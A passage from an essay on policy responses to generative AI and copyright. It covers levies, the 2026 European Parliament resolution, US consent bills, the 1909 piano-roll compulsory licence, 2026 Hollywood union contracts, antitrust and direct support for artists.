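The society could instead divide the money among artists. If 500,000 working artists shared the $1 billion equally, each would get $2,000. That would avoid most of the tracing, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a working artist, and payments would depend little on whose work a developer used. Samuelson's objection about the value of each work applies most strongly to a scheme that tries to pay for each work, and less to a levy that lawmakers openly treat as support for creators.

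Samuelson also recalls a levy that failed because the technology changed. In 1992 Congress put a small charge on digital audio recorders and blank digital media to compensate the music industry for home copying. The computer industry had got hard drives excluded, and an appeals court later held that the law didn't cover an early MP3 player. People kept copying music, but on devices exempt from the charge. A levy on "generative AI subscriptions" could fail in the same way if firms bundled AI into search engines and office software. A charge on revenue from any product that includes a generator would be harder to avoid, but it would lead to disputes over how much of a search engine's income comes from AI.

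### What lawmakers have proposed

The European Parliament did not follow its own study. In March 2026 it adopted a resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). The resolution asks for voluntary collective licences in each sector, not a compulsory one. It also calls for developers to be fully open about their training data, and for courts to presume that those who aren't have infringed copyright unless they prove otherwise. This would shift the burden of proof in cases like *Getty*, where the owner could not show where the developer had copied its pictures.

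The resolution has no legal force, because only the European Commission can propose EU laws. The Commission welcomed the resolution in July in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), but this does not commit it to proposing a law.

The American bills concern consent and disclosure, not fees. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025 would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted work without express consent. Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act, reintroduced the same month, would let copyright owners get a subpoena to find out whether a developer had used their work. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Samuelson thinks Congress is too dysfunctional to pass even a well-designed compulsory licence.

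### Piano rolls

In 1909, Congress passed a law requiring companies to pay songwriters for music copied onto player piano rolls. A player piano plays by itself from a paper roll with holes punched in it. In the early 1900s, manufacturers sold rolls of popular songs without paying the songwriters, who were in much the same position as creators today. The White-Smith Music Publishing Company sued the Apollo Company, which sold player pianos and rolls, over two songs.

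In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), the Supreme Court ruled for Apollo, holding that a copy of a musical work had to be something a person could read as music. Nobody read piano rolls, so the Court considered them parts of a machine, not copies. Justice Holmes accepted the result because of earlier rulings, but he thought that anything that mechanically reproduced the sounds should in principle count as a copy. The Court said that changing the law was up to Congress.

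The next year Congress gave songwriters a right over mechanical reproductions of their music. Lawmakers worried that this would let one big manufacturer, the Aeolian Company, control the market, because it had already signed exclusive deals with many music publishers. So they added a compulsory licence. Once a song's owner had let anyone make a roll or record of it, everyone else could make their own for two cents a copy. Carrier and Slater's fear that licensing would leave AI to a few giants is much the same.

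*Using Past Legislation as a Template for Future AI Licensing Legislation* (Keeley, 2025) proposes Section 115 of the Copyright Act, the current version of that licence, as a model for AI. Such a law is hard to keep up to date. From 2004 to 2007, Keeley, then a lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee's chairman, led weekly negotiations over a bill to adapt the paper-based system to digital music. The two-cent rate stayed in force until 1978, by which time inflation had taken away more than four-fifths of its value.

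The piano roll precedent supports critics of the AI firms in one respect, because Congress didn't conclude that copyright was working as designed when lawful piano rolls competed with sheet music. It also supports EFF's view that Congress, not the courts, should respond to new technology.

The comparison with piano rolls is weaker when it comes to deciding whom to pay. A piano roll plays one song, so the manufacturer knew who was owed two cents. A song from Suno may draw on millions of recordings without resembling any of them. Under Section 115, a songwriter also earns money each time someone sells a copy of her song, so her income grows with the machine's success. But an AI generator can succeed without anyone playing her songs.

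The 1909 law also gave nothing to the pianists who lost work in bars, cinemas and homes to the player piano, because they had not written the songs and so had no rights to license. An illustrator today is like the songwriter when it comes to her 400 existing pictures, but like the pianist when the card company generates its next picture instead of hiring her. A licence on the 1909 model could pay her for the existing pictures, but it would not bring back the lost commission.

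### Bargaining by creative workers

Unions can bargain over the commission itself, at least for workers whose employers have signed a union contract. In April 2026, members of the Writers Guild of America approved a contract that runs until 1 May 2030, with about 90 percent in favour, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026).

The Writers Guild of America's 2026 contract keeps the protections won in 2023, including the ban on making writers use AI. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must now also tell the Guild in writing, according to the Guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026). The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any pay for the writers, but the studio doesn't have to agree to pay anything. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its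 extra-long new contract* concluded that licensing scripts for AI training would become only slightly more burdensome.

The Guild got money elsewhere. Studios agreed to put $280 million more into the writers' health fund, raising their contribution from 13 percent of covered earnings to 16.25 percent in the first year, partly by moving money from the parental leave fund. The health fund was a priority because fewer writers had work and the cost of care had risen sharply. So a weaker job market, which AI could make worse, also left the union with less room to bargain over AI.

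Actors approved their own four-year deal in June 2026. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent of voters supported it, although only about 19 percent of eligible members voted. Union leaders said it protects actors against synthetic performers. Both unions have agreed to longer terms than the usual three years, which gives studios more certainty but means that clauses written in 2026 will have to cover the AI of 2030.

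Collective bargaining can protect jobs in a way a licence fee can't, because a union can negotiate over how an employer uses AI whether or not anyone has infringed copyright. But a union contract won't protect writers' jobs if audiences move from studio films to AI videos made by firms that haven't signed it.

Tang and Doctorow both want to extend workers' power. Tang argues that the studios' need to own copyright helps sustain the market for creative work, especially in unionised film and television. She would therefore deny copyright to AI-made works to protect workers, not because human creativity is special. Doctorow wants other creative workers to be able to bargain across a whole industry, as Hollywood writers do.

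American antitrust law generally treats freelance illustrators and novelists, unlike employees, as separate businesses, so illustrators who agreed on a minimum price for a harbour picture could be accused of price-fixing. Since 2022, European Commission guidelines have let some self-employed people bargain together over pay. Even if illustrators could bargain together, they would have little leverage over a card company that is happy with AI pictures, but more over publishers and studios that want original characters they can own.

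Antitrust law can also help creators. Tang cites *United States v. Bertelsmann*, the 2022 case in which a judge stopped Penguin Random House from buying its rival Simon & Schuster. The government argued that authors would be paid less because fewer publishers would compete for their books. The same reasoning could apply to a merger between companies that buy training licences, although antitrust law can't create demand for work that buyers no longer want.

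### Leaving copyright alone

EFF, the Justice Department and many AI firms would leave copyright as it is, with training generally treated as fair use. They can point out that every remedy would hurt someone other than the AI firms. Individual licences favour companies with the biggest archives, and users largely end up paying for royalties. Nonprofit research groups that train models could also lose out. Samuelson notes that the defendants in nearly all the American cases are big technology companies, which have no reason to ask the courts to treat nonprofit researchers differently. A broad ruling against fair use might therefore affect university researchers whom the judges hadn't considered.

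History also gives this view some support. Samuelson compares today's warnings with those of David Ladd, the head of the Copyright Office in the early 1980s, who thought that photocopiers, video recorders and home taping would devastate the copyright industries. The Supreme Court allowed video recorders in 1984, and film studios later made a great deal of money selling films on tape. If Congress had banned the machines or priced them out of reach, the studios might have lost that market.

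But the video recorder gave studios something new to sell, and it's not obvious what the equivalent would be for an illustrator. If copyright law stayed the same, human artists would bear losses like those on the stock-image site, while buyers, newcomers and the companies that run the generators would gain.

Governments could support creators without changing copyright law. In a pilot that began in 2022, Ireland paid 2,000 artists, chosen by lottery from eligible applicants, €325 a week without requiring them to produce particular work. That is €16,900 a year, compared with $80 from the hypothetical levy on pictures. A tax on AI companies could fund something similar for many more people. The scheme wouldn't need a list of training data or a ruling on fair use, but it would have to compete with other public spending, and artists could lose it at the next budget.
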